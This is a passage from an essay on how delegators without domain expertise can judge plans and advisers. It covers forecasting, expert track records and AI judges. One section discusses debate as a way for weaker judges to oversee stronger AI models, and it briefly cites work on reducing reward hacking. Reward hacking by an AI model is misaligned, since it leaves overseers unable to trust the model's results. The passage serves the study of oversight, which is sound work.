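She lacked only a small piece of domain knowledge, which she could have found in ten minutes with a growers' handbook. A generalist who habitually asks "What else has to happen for this to work?" has a fair chance of getting it from the planner. But the question helps only if the planner knows the answer, and a planner who has overlooked pollination will probably talk about fertiliser instead.

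Her base rate has a similar gap. Almonds flower very early in the year, when frost can kill the blossom, and cold air collects in valley bottoms on still nights. If most of the surviving orchards are on slopes, a survival rate of one half is too high for a site on the valley floor. The treasurer can count orchards, but unless she knows about the frost, she has no reason to count those on slopes separately.

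### The outside view in Edinburgh

Psychologists say a forecaster takes the *outside view* when judging a plan by the record of similar plans, and the *inside view* when working from the details of the plan itself. Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called *reference-class forecasting*. The forecaster chooses a class of finished projects, works out how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and raises the new estimate accordingly. The less risk of an overrun the client will accept, the larger the increase.

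Consultants applied the procedure in 2004 to a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh, a case Flyvbjerg describes in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added about a quarter for contingencies, which made £320 million. In the class of past rail projects, half had overrun by no more than 40 per cent, and four-fifths by no more than 57 per cent. The city therefore needed about £357 million for an even chance of staying within its budget, and £400 million for an 80 per cent chance:

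*255 × 1.40 ≈ 357* and *255 × 1.57 ≈ 400*.

This arithmetic is easy, but it depends on an earlier decision to class the tram as a railway. Trams also run along streets, and for road projects the uplift for an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget was only 32 per cent. Using that figure would have given a budget of £337 million, more than £60 million lower.

Even a forecast based on the rail class may have been too optimistic. Edinburgh never built the second line as planned. The shorter line it opened in 2014, which used part of the same route, cost £776 million. Much of the trouble came from moving the pipes and cables under old streets, which most railway projects don't have to do. An engineer who had laid tram tracks in an old city might have asked for a class of only such tramways.

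That class would have been small, which would have made its overrun rate harder to estimate. If 40 out of 100 rail projects overran badly, the underlying rate is probably between 31 and 50 per cent, but if two out of five old-city tramways did, it could be anything from about 12 to 77 per cent. A forecaster cannot decide from statistics alone whether the closer match is worth having fewer cases, and also needs some idea of what makes tramways overrun.

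### Generalists against specialists

On some questions, specialist knowledge has turned out to help very little. Over about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that specialists forecasting in their own fields barely beat experts from other fields who followed the news. Simple formulas that extended the recent trend did better than both groups.

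Tetlock also tested undergraduates who had read only a short briefing on each country, and they did much worse. So some knowledge helped a lot, but beyond that, more hardly helped. One explanation is that a well-read generalist reasons as well as a specialist. Another is that nobody can foresee much about politics several years ahead, so a specialist has little extra to know. If the second explanation is right, the result would not apply to floodwalls, where an engineer can know a great deal that a well-read journalist does not.

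In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked forecasters to predict what an intervention would do, which is closer to judging a plan. Online workers alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes under incentives that included different rates of pay, payments to charity and comparisons with other workers. The forecasters, who included 208 academic experts as well as students and online workers, saw the results for three of the incentives and predicted the average output under 15 others.

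The academics' predictions were closer to the results than the non-experts' predictions, but the non-experts ranked the schemes about as well. Among the academics, neither seniority nor citation count was associated with accuracy. An employer who only wanted to find the best scheme could have asked students, but one who needed to know whether a scheme would repay its cost had more reason to ask academics.

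The non-experts did know something about this domain, though. Everybody has worked for a reward, and the online workers regularly did tasks like these. The three known results also gave all the forecasters a scale for their predictions, which a delegator with an unprecedented plan does not have.

The best evidence for general skill comes from *superforecasters*, the people with the best records in the forecasting tournaments that Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues ran. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could separate events that would happen from those that would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The questions came from many fields, and the superforecasters had no special training in most of them.

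Superforecasters usually start from a historical base rate and adjust it slightly for whatever is unusual about the present. This has worked badly for forecasting AI progress. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the outcome. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, while the superforecasters were still underestimating.

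A 2022 tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters provides similar evidence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which ran it, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of the gold-medal performance it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, while the domain experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Both groups thought the result unlikely, and one event proves little, but the experts' estimate was nearly four times as high. When progress in a field is accelerating, a forecaster has to understand why in order to judge how far to trust past trends.

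### What AI forecasters add

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions about future events. In April 2026, the superforecasters' median forecast still led the best AI system 70.9 to 67.9 on the Forecasting Research Institute's *ForecastBench*, according to the leaderboard reproduced in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). By July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

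In its reply, *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although teams usually do better. Later contests with fresh human forecasts answer the first objection. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, and other AIs came second and fifth. Metaculus also pits ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be luck. A year earlier they had won by 20 points.

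The leading AI systems search for current news and data before they forecast, and their underlying models were trained on a large part of what specialists have written. Their success therefore doesn't show that reasoning can replace knowledge. They are like a generalist with an enormous library and time to use it, and they would soon solve the treasurer's almond problem.

Forecasters receive some of the domain knowledge with the question. On ForecastBench, many questions include the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested the forecasters with enough resolved market questions and found that none of them, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the price after he corrected for the number of tests. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. A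 market price sums up what many bettors know, including some specialists, and the cooperative has no such price for its orchard.

Most forecasting tournament questions are about whether something will happen, but a delegator judging a plan must predict what will happen *if* somebody carries it out. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the article thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but would not guess whether it was ahead of an average smart person.

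Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Towns with flood barriers may well flood more often than towns without them, because people build barriers where floods come. A high chance of flooding in towns with barriers is therefore no argument against building one. The delegator wants to know what the barrier itself would change. Outside an experiment, nobody sees the same town both with and without a barrier, so forecasts of its effect are hard to score. The institute's researchers use the strategy game Freeciv as a substitute. They can load a saved game, change one decision, play on many times and observe what difference the decision made.

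### Which of two research ideas will work

AI research offers a closer parallel to judging plans, because published papers record what happened when someone tried an idea. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked which method did better on most of the tests in the paper. They used 6,000 older pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. At least one idea in every test pair was newer than anything in the training data of their main model, GPT-4.1.

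Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so Wen and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the model chose the better idea both times. This rule changes what counts as chance. A model that always picks the first option scores zero. One that guesses separately each time scores 25 per cent on average, and one that guesses once per pair and keeps that answer scores 50 per cent.

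If *c* is the share of pairs that a model gets right in both orders, and *s* is the share on which its answer changes with the order, then

*strict score = c* and *ordinary accuracy = c + s/2*.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used the same rule on a separate collection of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, keeping 869 for testing. They trained small models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Because the two collections contain different pairs, scores in the table can be compared only within a collection.

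| Model | Collection | Strict score before training | After training on past pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Wen and colleagues | 51.9% | 77.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Wen and colleagues | 45.0% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | Mule and colleagues | 20.1% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mule and colleagues | 30.0% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5 | Mule and colleagues | 61.1% | not trained |

Wen and colleagues conclude that untrained models do no better than guessing, which is a little harsh. If GPT-4.1 changed its answer on a fifth of the pairs, for example, its ordinary accuracy was about 62 per cent. Either way, it was far below the 77 per cent it reached after training, and the stronger reasoning model o3 did about as poorly without training.

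Some of the improvement from training may also come simply from learning to ignore the order in which the ideas are presented. Qwen3 started below the 25 per cent expected from coin tosses, and consistent guessing alone would have raised its score to 50. The remaining 27 points must come from telling good ideas from bad ones.

#### The comparison with experts

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Groups of five judged 45 of the test pairs, each group on a topic its members knew. They spent about nine minutes on each pair and decided by majority vote. The groups were right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent) and the trained system on 29 (64.4 per cent). The scoring rule favoured the experts because they saw each pair in only one order.

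But the gap is seven pairs. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 77 per cent for the system and from 35 to 63 per cent for the panels. If we treat the two scores as independent, the true gap could lie between 5 points in the panels' favour and 36 points in the system's. Wen and colleagues also picked the most accurate expert on each topic, and these experts together got 27 pairs right. However, they were chosen by their scores on the same pairs, which inflates their total.

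The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. An individual expert sided with the majority of the panel 75 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for five people tossing coins. Like the experts who scored research ideas for Si and colleagues, they seem to have had too little foresight for pooling their judgements to help much. They may have erred partly because sophistication attracted them, since they often backed the more mathematically complex idea when it was the worse one.

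These researchers were competent in their domain by any ordinary standard, averaging 19 papers each. But the trained model had learned from thousands of comparisons with known results, while a researcher may see only a few dozen in enough detail to learn from them. The model's advantage looks more like the loan officer's intuition than an engineer's theory, because GPT-4.1 improved when trained on outcomes alone but not when trained on explanations it had written itself.

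That intuition must also work on ideas that nobody has tried. Researchers later carried out unpublished ideas from an earlier study, and Wen and colleagues tested their system on 33 comparisons involving these ideas. It was right on 21 (63.6 per cent), but with so few cases its true accuracy could be below one half.

#### What general ability contributed

GPT-3.5, in the second row of the table, trained on the same 6,000 pairs as GPT-4.1 but gained less than nine points, so past cases alone don't explain GPT-4.1's much larger gain. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 gained more because it reasons better and because its training data included research published after September 2021, when GPT-3.5's knowledge stops.

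The same pattern appears in the small models, which have no obvious difference in size. Llama scored higher than Qwen3 before training and more than 20 points lower afterwards. Qwen3 was evidently the more capable learner and got more out of the same cases, so general ability made domain experience more valuable here but did not replace it. On this evidence, a delegator who reasons well should learn a field faster than one who does not, but would still have to learn it.

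Reading helped too, though less than training. On 600 of the test pairs, Wen and colleagues let the untrained GPT-4.1 look up earlier papers. Summaries of whole papers raised its score from 42 to 53 per cent, but abstracts alone lowered it to 39. An abstract usually leaves out the detailed comparisons that show which component produced the result. A page of headline findings may likewise worsen a delegator's judgement.

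In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a one-paragraph digest of a field's recent papers instead of 20 abstracts. At least one of its five forecasts matched later research in 76 per cent of cases, up from 49 per cent with the abstracts. They warn that a broad forecast matches later papers more easily than a precise one. The study also tested only whether the model could predict what researchers would try, not whether it could predict what would work.

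GPT-5's score of 61.1 per cent is the best in the table for general ability without special training. It is higher than a judge would get by guessing and sticking to the guess, though GPT-5 may have read about some of these methods and their results, many of which were several years old. The small trained model, Qwen3, beat it by 16 points in natural-language processing. On newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, Qwen3 scored 45.7 per cent and GPT-5 46.0. Both scores are slightly below what consistent guessing would get, so neither shows any skill. Because the newer pairs differed in both field and date, these results don't show how much of the drop came from leaving the domain.

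### Judging an answer one could not have given

Seeing a full answer may not make up for not knowing how to produce one. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AI judges in business and finance. Financial professionals wrote 160 difficult questions with answers, then marked 1,200 language model responses to these and some harder general questions. When AI judges marked the same responses without a correct answer to refer to, they agreed well with the professionals only on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves.

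A question in the dataset for *No Free Labels* shows how a judge without domain knowledge can approve a wrong answer. A company buys equipment for $10 million at the start of the year, expects it to last five years, and revalues it at $12 million at the end of the year. The gain is $4 million, because an accountant first deducts a year's depreciation, normally a fifth of the price, which leaves $8 million in the books. A response that leaves out depreciation would put the gain at $2 million, and its argument could still be clear and consistent. A judge who would have made the same mistake will approve it.

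This is some evidence against the idea that checking is much easier than producing, at least for questions that depend on a fact or a convention. The judge has to be able to do the step the answer depends on. But the evidence does not show that the judge needs all of the planner's skill, because answering one accounting question takes far less skill than designing a company's accounts.

Expert-written reference answers largely fixed the problem. A general reasoner is good at comparing two answers, so once an expert has solved a problem, any number of non-experts can grade answers to it. A cooperative could use a handbook's model orchard as a reference in the same way. Someone must still supply the references, and using a weak judge does not save much of that work. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no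 statistical correction can reduce the number of verified answers needed by more than half. If nobody has tried a plan, there may be no verified answer to supply.

### How new the plan is

A treasurer judging a proposal for an ordinary almond orchard can rely heavily on general reasoning. Growers have planted thousands of these orchards and written down what goes wrong. With a few days' reading, a base rate for similar sites and a good plan to compare it with, she might judge the proposal nearly as well as a farmer. The trained models did well under much the same conditions, with thousands of past cases, recorded results, and new cases that resembled the old ones.

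Suppose instead that the planner proposes a newly bred variety in a country where nobody grows almonds. If most attempts to introduce a new crop fail, she would be right to start out doubtful. But she cannot infer from that base rate whether this variety will survive this climate, and no handbook lists what it needs. A botanist might not know either, but would at least know which properties of the tree to ask about and which of them nobody had measured.

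Most plans fall between these two. The new variety would still need fences, pipes and pickers, whose cost the treasurer can judge from other orchards. She could then spend what she has on expert knowledge about the tree itself. But it is hard to know which parts are new, since an unfamiliar part may look ordinary even to experts, as lithium-7 did to the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb.

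## Relying on other people's judgement

The treasurer with the new almond variety can pay a botanist to judge it. But she has to choose the botanist, and she knows no more botany when choosing than when reading the plan. If only a botanist can recognise a good botanist, she faces the same difficulty earlier, when she decides whom to hire.

### Telling a doctor from a quack

In Plato's *Charmides* (translated by Lamb, 1927), Socrates argues that only a doctor can tell a doctor from a pretender. Critias has defined temperance as a "science of science", the ability to know what one knows and does not know. Socrates says that if we could also recognise this in others, we would leave whatever we did not understand to people who did, and households and states would run without error. But he cannot see how anyone could do it. To test whether a man is a doctor, we must ask whether what he says about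 health and disease is true and whether what he does about them is right, and only someone who knows medicine can judge either.

Socrates's examiner studies the doctor's words and treatments but not the patients. A layman who cannot judge a prescription can still count how many patients recover and compare that with how many people recover without treatment.

People can test others for a skill even if they lack it completely themselves. Suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He shows them to a friend, either swaps them behind his back or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A friend who was guessing would have about a one in a thousand chance of being right ten times in a row. The test works because the colour-blind man knows the right answer each time and can keep asking. A patient choosing a surgeon for a single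 operation doesn't know the right answer and can't repeat the test.

### Five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice with no time to become an expert can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and their track records. Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argued that using any of these properly takes the expertise that the novice lacks. If Levy is right, a city official who knows no engineering could not properly use them to decide which of two engineers to believe about whether a proposed floodwall would hold.

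The official cannot tell whether most of the engineers' technical statements are true, but he may notice that one engineer answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman considers this inference reasonable but delicate, because practised debaters also reply quickly and smoothly. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to look better than an expert every time, unless the expert is a skilled debater too. The official can use this evidence long before any storm comes, but it covers only the objections that someone has thought to raise.

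Counting how many other experts agree looks easier. Goldman used probability theory to show how little the count may mean. Let *H* be the claim that the wall will hold, and suppose engineers X and Y both believe it. Their agreement should multiply the official's odds on *H* by

*[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y agrees with X | H true) / P(Y agrees with X | H false)]*.

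The first factor is X's likelihood ratio, and the second is what Y's approval adds. Suppose X approves 80 per cent of sound walls and 20 per cent of unsound ones, a ratio of 4. If Y is equally accurate and judges independently, their joint approval has a ratio of 16. If Y goes along with nine in ten of X's approvals whether or not the wall is sound, the ratio stays at 4. If Y accepts nine in ten of X's correct approvals but only six in ten of the mistaken ones, the ratio is 6.

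The official therefore has to know whether Y ran separate tests, looked hard for faults in X's reasoning, or took X's word. Levy points out that experts properly take one another's word for a great deal, and that knowing how much is proper requires knowledge of the field. Agreement is least informative for plans without precedent, because the experts may all be extending the same theory to conditions that none of them has observed. For example, agreement from a hundred physicists who shared the Castle Bravo designers' assumption about lithium-7 would have added very little support for the designers' estimate.

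Credentials are also a kind of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners accept. The official can look them up in minutes and rule out impostors. But they won't help him choose between two qualified engineers, and Levy observes that in lasting disputes both sides have excellent credentials. Examiners also can't certify that someone understands a kind of wall that nobody has built.

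Interests are often easy to discover as well. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those funded by non-profit organisations had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap may arise because companies fund studies of drugs they expect to do well, but a reader still has reason to be warier of the company reports. Interests matter more when outcomes come late, because an engineer who will have retired before the storm has less to fear from a bad design. But the official learns from this only who has a motive to mislead him, which doesn't help him choose between two disinterested engineers who disagree.

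### Why track records carry the most weight

Goldman thought a track record might be the novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Today only an astronomer can say whether the prediction is true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe can check by looking up. A novice who has watched an astronomer get many such predictions right can infer that the astronomer knows something, without learning any astronomy. Luck is an unlikely explanation when each question has a great many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of thousands and the patient recovers. A record of correct predictions is more direct evidence of the ability to predict than arguments, credentials and the other signs that usually accompany it.

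A delegator who relies on an expert's track record is checking the results of earlier tasks. This works only if those results were visible, came promptly and could be traced to the expert's work, and if the earlier tasks resemble the present one.

It can take decades to learn whether a flood barrier works. Suppose a firm built twenty walls forty years ago in different places, each designed to withstand a storm expected once in 200 years. All twenty are still standing, but only about four will have faced such a storm. Even if the firm's walls fail in a quarter of such storms, the firm would have nearly a one-in-three chance of a perfect record.

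A novice finds it even harder to judge whether a new case resembles an expert's past successes, because that requires some idea of what makes the new case different. Levy notes that when new brake pads work well, that shows the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people disputed whether epidemiologists or economists had the relevant expertise to advise on lockdowns.

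Goldman hoped that a few verified records could support much wider trust, because proven experts train other people and can vouch for them. A simulation in Alice Huang's *Track Records* suggests how this could fail. Her simulated scientists estimate how often a coin lands heads. Each tosses the coin and predicts the next toss, and all of them can see how accurate the others' predictions have been. When the scientists partly adopted the beliefs of those with the best records, they became less accurate than when they relied on their own tosses. Respect also became a poorer guide to who was right, because the community settled too early on the opinions of a few. An outsider who trusted the most respected scientist would have shared the error. The simulation is much simpler than real science, but real scientists also rarely have records as complete and public as these.

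### Fields where outsiders cannot see success

In some fields, outsiders cannot check the results. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field obvious if ordinary people can recognise its successes, as they can when a mechanic gets a car to start. He calls other fields subtle, such as number theory, where he cannot tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. Outsiders can sometimes judge a subtle field through an obvious one that depends on it. Few people can assess particle physics, for example, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and their reactors work. A subtle field with no such link is a *cognitive island*, where only experts can recognise other experts.

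Nguyen's most likely examples of fields that outsiders cannot check are morality and art, though he allows that perhaps no field is completely closed to outside checks. Other fields are so hard to check that, for a while, outsiders are no better off than if checking were impossible. His example is high finance before the mortgage crash, which he calls a "cognitive swamp" because outsiders could in principle have checked it, but only with great difficulty.

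A good record with building foundations would not have been evidence that an engineer would foresee the gap that opened in the soil in New Orleans. Engineers use much the same soil mechanics for foundations as for floodwalls, and anyone can see that the buildings stand, but an ordinary foundation does not have a canal rising against it and opening a gap in the soil. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check the new part of a plan, even in a field whose ordinary work is easy to check.

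On an island, delegators with fairly good judgement may still find good advisers. Those with poor judgement tend to pick advisers who share their mistakes, and the advice then makes those mistakes worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and argues that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

John Wentworth, who doubted that expertise is easier to verify than to generate, has argued that money does not solve the problem either. Smallpox killed Louis XV of France in May 1774, although he could afford any doctor in Europe. During the same wave of smallpox, an English dairy farmer named Benjamin Jesty scratched pus from a cow with cowpox into the arms of his wife and two children. None of them ever caught smallpox. Wentworth argues that even if the king had offered a fortune for such a method, he could not have picked Jesty out from the crowd of people selling useless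 cures. Jesty also had hardly any track record in 1774. The best evidence that he was right accumulated over decades, as his family lived through repeated outbreaks.

Wentworth's readers suggested several ways for a novice to do better. One was to look for people who correct popular misconceptions, since a fraud has no reason to contradict what customers already believe. Another reader replied that some frauds make their living by "correcting" misconceptions. Someone else recommended starting with sources one already trusts and following their recommendations to others. Another suggestion was to rely on contests, like the public duels of sixteenth-century algebraists or the videos of a lock-picker who opens commercial locks. Wentworth objected that locks may not be a building's weak point, so a buyer who hires the best lock-picker may still have the wrong expert. He advised reading a few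 different viewpoints, looking at people's incentives and, where it really matters, learning the field. Neither he nor his readers gave data on how well these methods work.

Levy concludes that people use evidence like Goldman's to extend their trust from sources they already trust to new ones. This works for people who start with good sources, but it doesn't help those who start with bad ones or don't know where to start. His case is strongest for long public disputes such as the one over climate change, where skilled people have worked to make the weaker side look credible. Disputes that easily available evidence could settle have probably ended already, so the lasting ones make such evidence look less useful than it is to someone hiring an ordinary engineer. Levy also allows that choosing between two experts' answers arguably takes less expertise than working out an answer, which fits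 the view that a delegator needs some domain skill, though less than the planner has.

### Setting advisers against each other

The official could also ask each engineer to look for flaws in the other's case. As Christiano argued, a judge can often confirm a flaw someone else has found. In New Orleans, a critic could have shown the official the plot of soil tests and let him count the measurements below the designers' line. If the designers had answered that the clay under the levee was strong enough, the critic could have replied that the clay beside it was weaker. The official would then have had to settle one narrow question, perhaps with a textbook, instead of judging the whole design.

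AI researchers call this arrangement *debate* and study it as a way for people or weaker AI models to supervise stronger ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems or abstract puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether its answers were correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the solver defend its answer. Judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers. The critics gave them something to check, such as an input that would make the program fail. A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

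In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked much less once a critic was present, and treated the critic's objection as one more opinion to summarise. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that a critic helps only if the judge also checks.

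Debate can also help human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between a true and a false claim, read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one claim, which was false half the time.

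These judges started below 50 per cent partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Even after the debate, people did only modestly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Groups that used weighted voting did better, reaching 65.3 per cent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

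Other studies also support using two opposed advisers rather than one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on factual claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 per cent, while a single adviser lowered it slightly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which AI judges agreed with a lone adviser more often as the adviser got stronger, which made them less accurate.

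None of these judges had to predict anything, because the questions of whether a program fails on the critic's input and whether a claim about COVID-19 is true already had answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the AI judge also makes no prediction and decides only whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used forecasting questions, but its AI forecasters read one another's reasoning and revised their own estimates, so no less knowledgeable judge had to choose between them. Elasky and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis that their result carries over to work that a program cannot check.

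A good critic can sometimes turn a prediction into a question that can be checked now. If a critic had asked the Castle Bravo designers for their measurements of lithium-7, even a judge who knew no physics could have told whether they had any, but someone would have had to think of asking.

Other bad plans have no decisive flaw. When the danger comes from small risks adding up over fifty steps, a critic who called any one step unsafe would be exaggerating. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a form of debate for arguments whose weak point is hard to locate. One side breaks its claim into smaller questions, and the other gives a probability for each answer instead of naming a mistake. The first side must then choose a probability it considers wrong, and the debate moves to that question.

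This suits a long plan, because the critic can accept that every step is probably safe and still argue that the whole plan is risky. But the judge must be able to settle the small questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some of these are likely to remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. It also warns that people who combine the answers as if their errors were independent will be overconfident about the whole.

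### How much to hand over

A delegator who has found a trustworthy adviser still has to choose which decisions to leave to that person. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) compare handing over any decision with handing over only decisions of a particular kind.

Even if the delegate shares all her goals, a delegator should hand over every possible decision only if she has what they call total trust:

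*E[X | the delegate expects X to be at least t] ≥ t*, for every quantity *X* and every number *t*.

If the delegator learns that the delegate expects a flood to reach at least three metres, she must expect at least three metres too, and the same must hold for profits, deaths and everything else. If their goals may differ, the requirement is stricter, and she would have to adopt the delegate's preferences between all the available actions once she learned what the delegate believes and wants. Hardly anyone meets either condition.

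Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose a delegator thinks rain is as likely as not, and is sure that her delegate will put the chance at 60 per cent if it is going to rain and at 40 per cent if it isn't. They will be offered a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Whatever the price, she does at least as well on average by letting the delegate decide whether to buy it as by deciding herself without hearing the forecast. At 50 cents, the delegate buys only when rain is coming and earns her 25 cents on average, while she would only break even by herself. She would still disagree with some of the delegate's choices. At 90 cents, the delegate would turn down the ticket even when rain was coming. If she had heard the forecast, she would know that the ticket was certain to pay.

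An adviser's knowledge can also make up for having different goals, up to a point. In another of their examples, a box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. On her own, Alice does best by always opening it, which brings her 2 on average. Bob knows one amount that is not in the box, and if he shared Alice's goals, his choices would bring her an average of 2.33. But Bob values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. His choices then bring her only about 1.92 on average, so she should keep the decision.

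Herrmann and colleagues note that delegators can learn by trial and error whom to trust with what, but that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. They recommend their calculation for one-off decisions instead. To use it, the delegator has to estimate how accurate the delegate is at this kind of problem. A city that has seen an engineer's foundations stand for twenty years can estimate how far to trust her with the next one, but it has much less evidence if she proposes her first floating flood barrier.

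## Trials, stages and early signs

A city considering an engineer's first floating barrier has little track record to go on, but it doesn't have to decide from the drawings alone. It could build a small barrier across a side channel, simulate a storm on a computer, approve the work in steps, or measure how much the gates leak in ordinary tides. Each of these would give the city some results before the main decision. Measuring leaks relies on an *early sign*, something that can be measured soon and that people take to indicate the later outcome.

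| Device | What the delegator can observe | What the delegator must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller trial | How the plan works on a small scale | Whether the trial resembles the real case |
| Simulation | What would happen if the simulator were right | Whether the simulator is right |
| Stages, with a stop after each | Whether each stage worked, before starting the next | Whether the stages can fail separately, so that trouble shows up before the last one |
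| Early sign | Something that has gone with the outcome in the past | Whether the sign still tracks the outcome under this plan |

### Small trials and simulations

In 1985 the Army Corps of Engineers tested a wall similar to the New Orleans floodwalls. It built a full-size section in the Atchafalaya Basin, west of the city, and raised water against it. As the wall bent, a gap opened between it and the soil, like the one that helped bring down the 17th Street Canal wall twenty years later. But a tarpaulin covered the gap, so the engineers did not see it. They concluded that they could drive the steel sheets under such walls less deeply than they had planned. A city official who read about the test would have had one more reason to approve the design, and would have noticed the problem only if they already suspected a gap.

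A simulation is easier to repeat than a trial, but every run has the same assumptions. Rerunning the Castle Bravo calculation would not have corrected the assumption about lithium-7. In 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord because a computer analysis had underestimated the shear stress in part of the structure by 47 per cent. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted that the base would fail at a depth of 62 metres, and it had failed at about 65. The method was sound, but the designers had modelled the critical joints too coarsely. A delegator who knows little about the domain can ask whether a simulator has reproduced past cases, but needs more knowledge to tell whether those cases tested the part of the model that matters now.

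### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that come too early. They may feel nothing, but those with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress the beats, assuming this would save lives. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide, two of these drugs.

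The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute first ran a pilot study comparing four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients. This study showed that doctors could recruit patients, adjust the doses and keep people on the treatment. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the pilot was too small to show whether any drug affected deaths. If the five groups were equal, each had 100 patients. At the death rates the main trial later found, about three patients would have died on the placebo and eight on one of the harmful drugs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

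The main trial started in 1987. Every patient first took a drug openly, and only those whose extra beats it suppressed went on to the next step, in which chance decided whether they received the drug or a placebo. By March 1989, 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients had reached that step. The trial therefore tested the drugs only on people in whom the early sign had already been good. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months:

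| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

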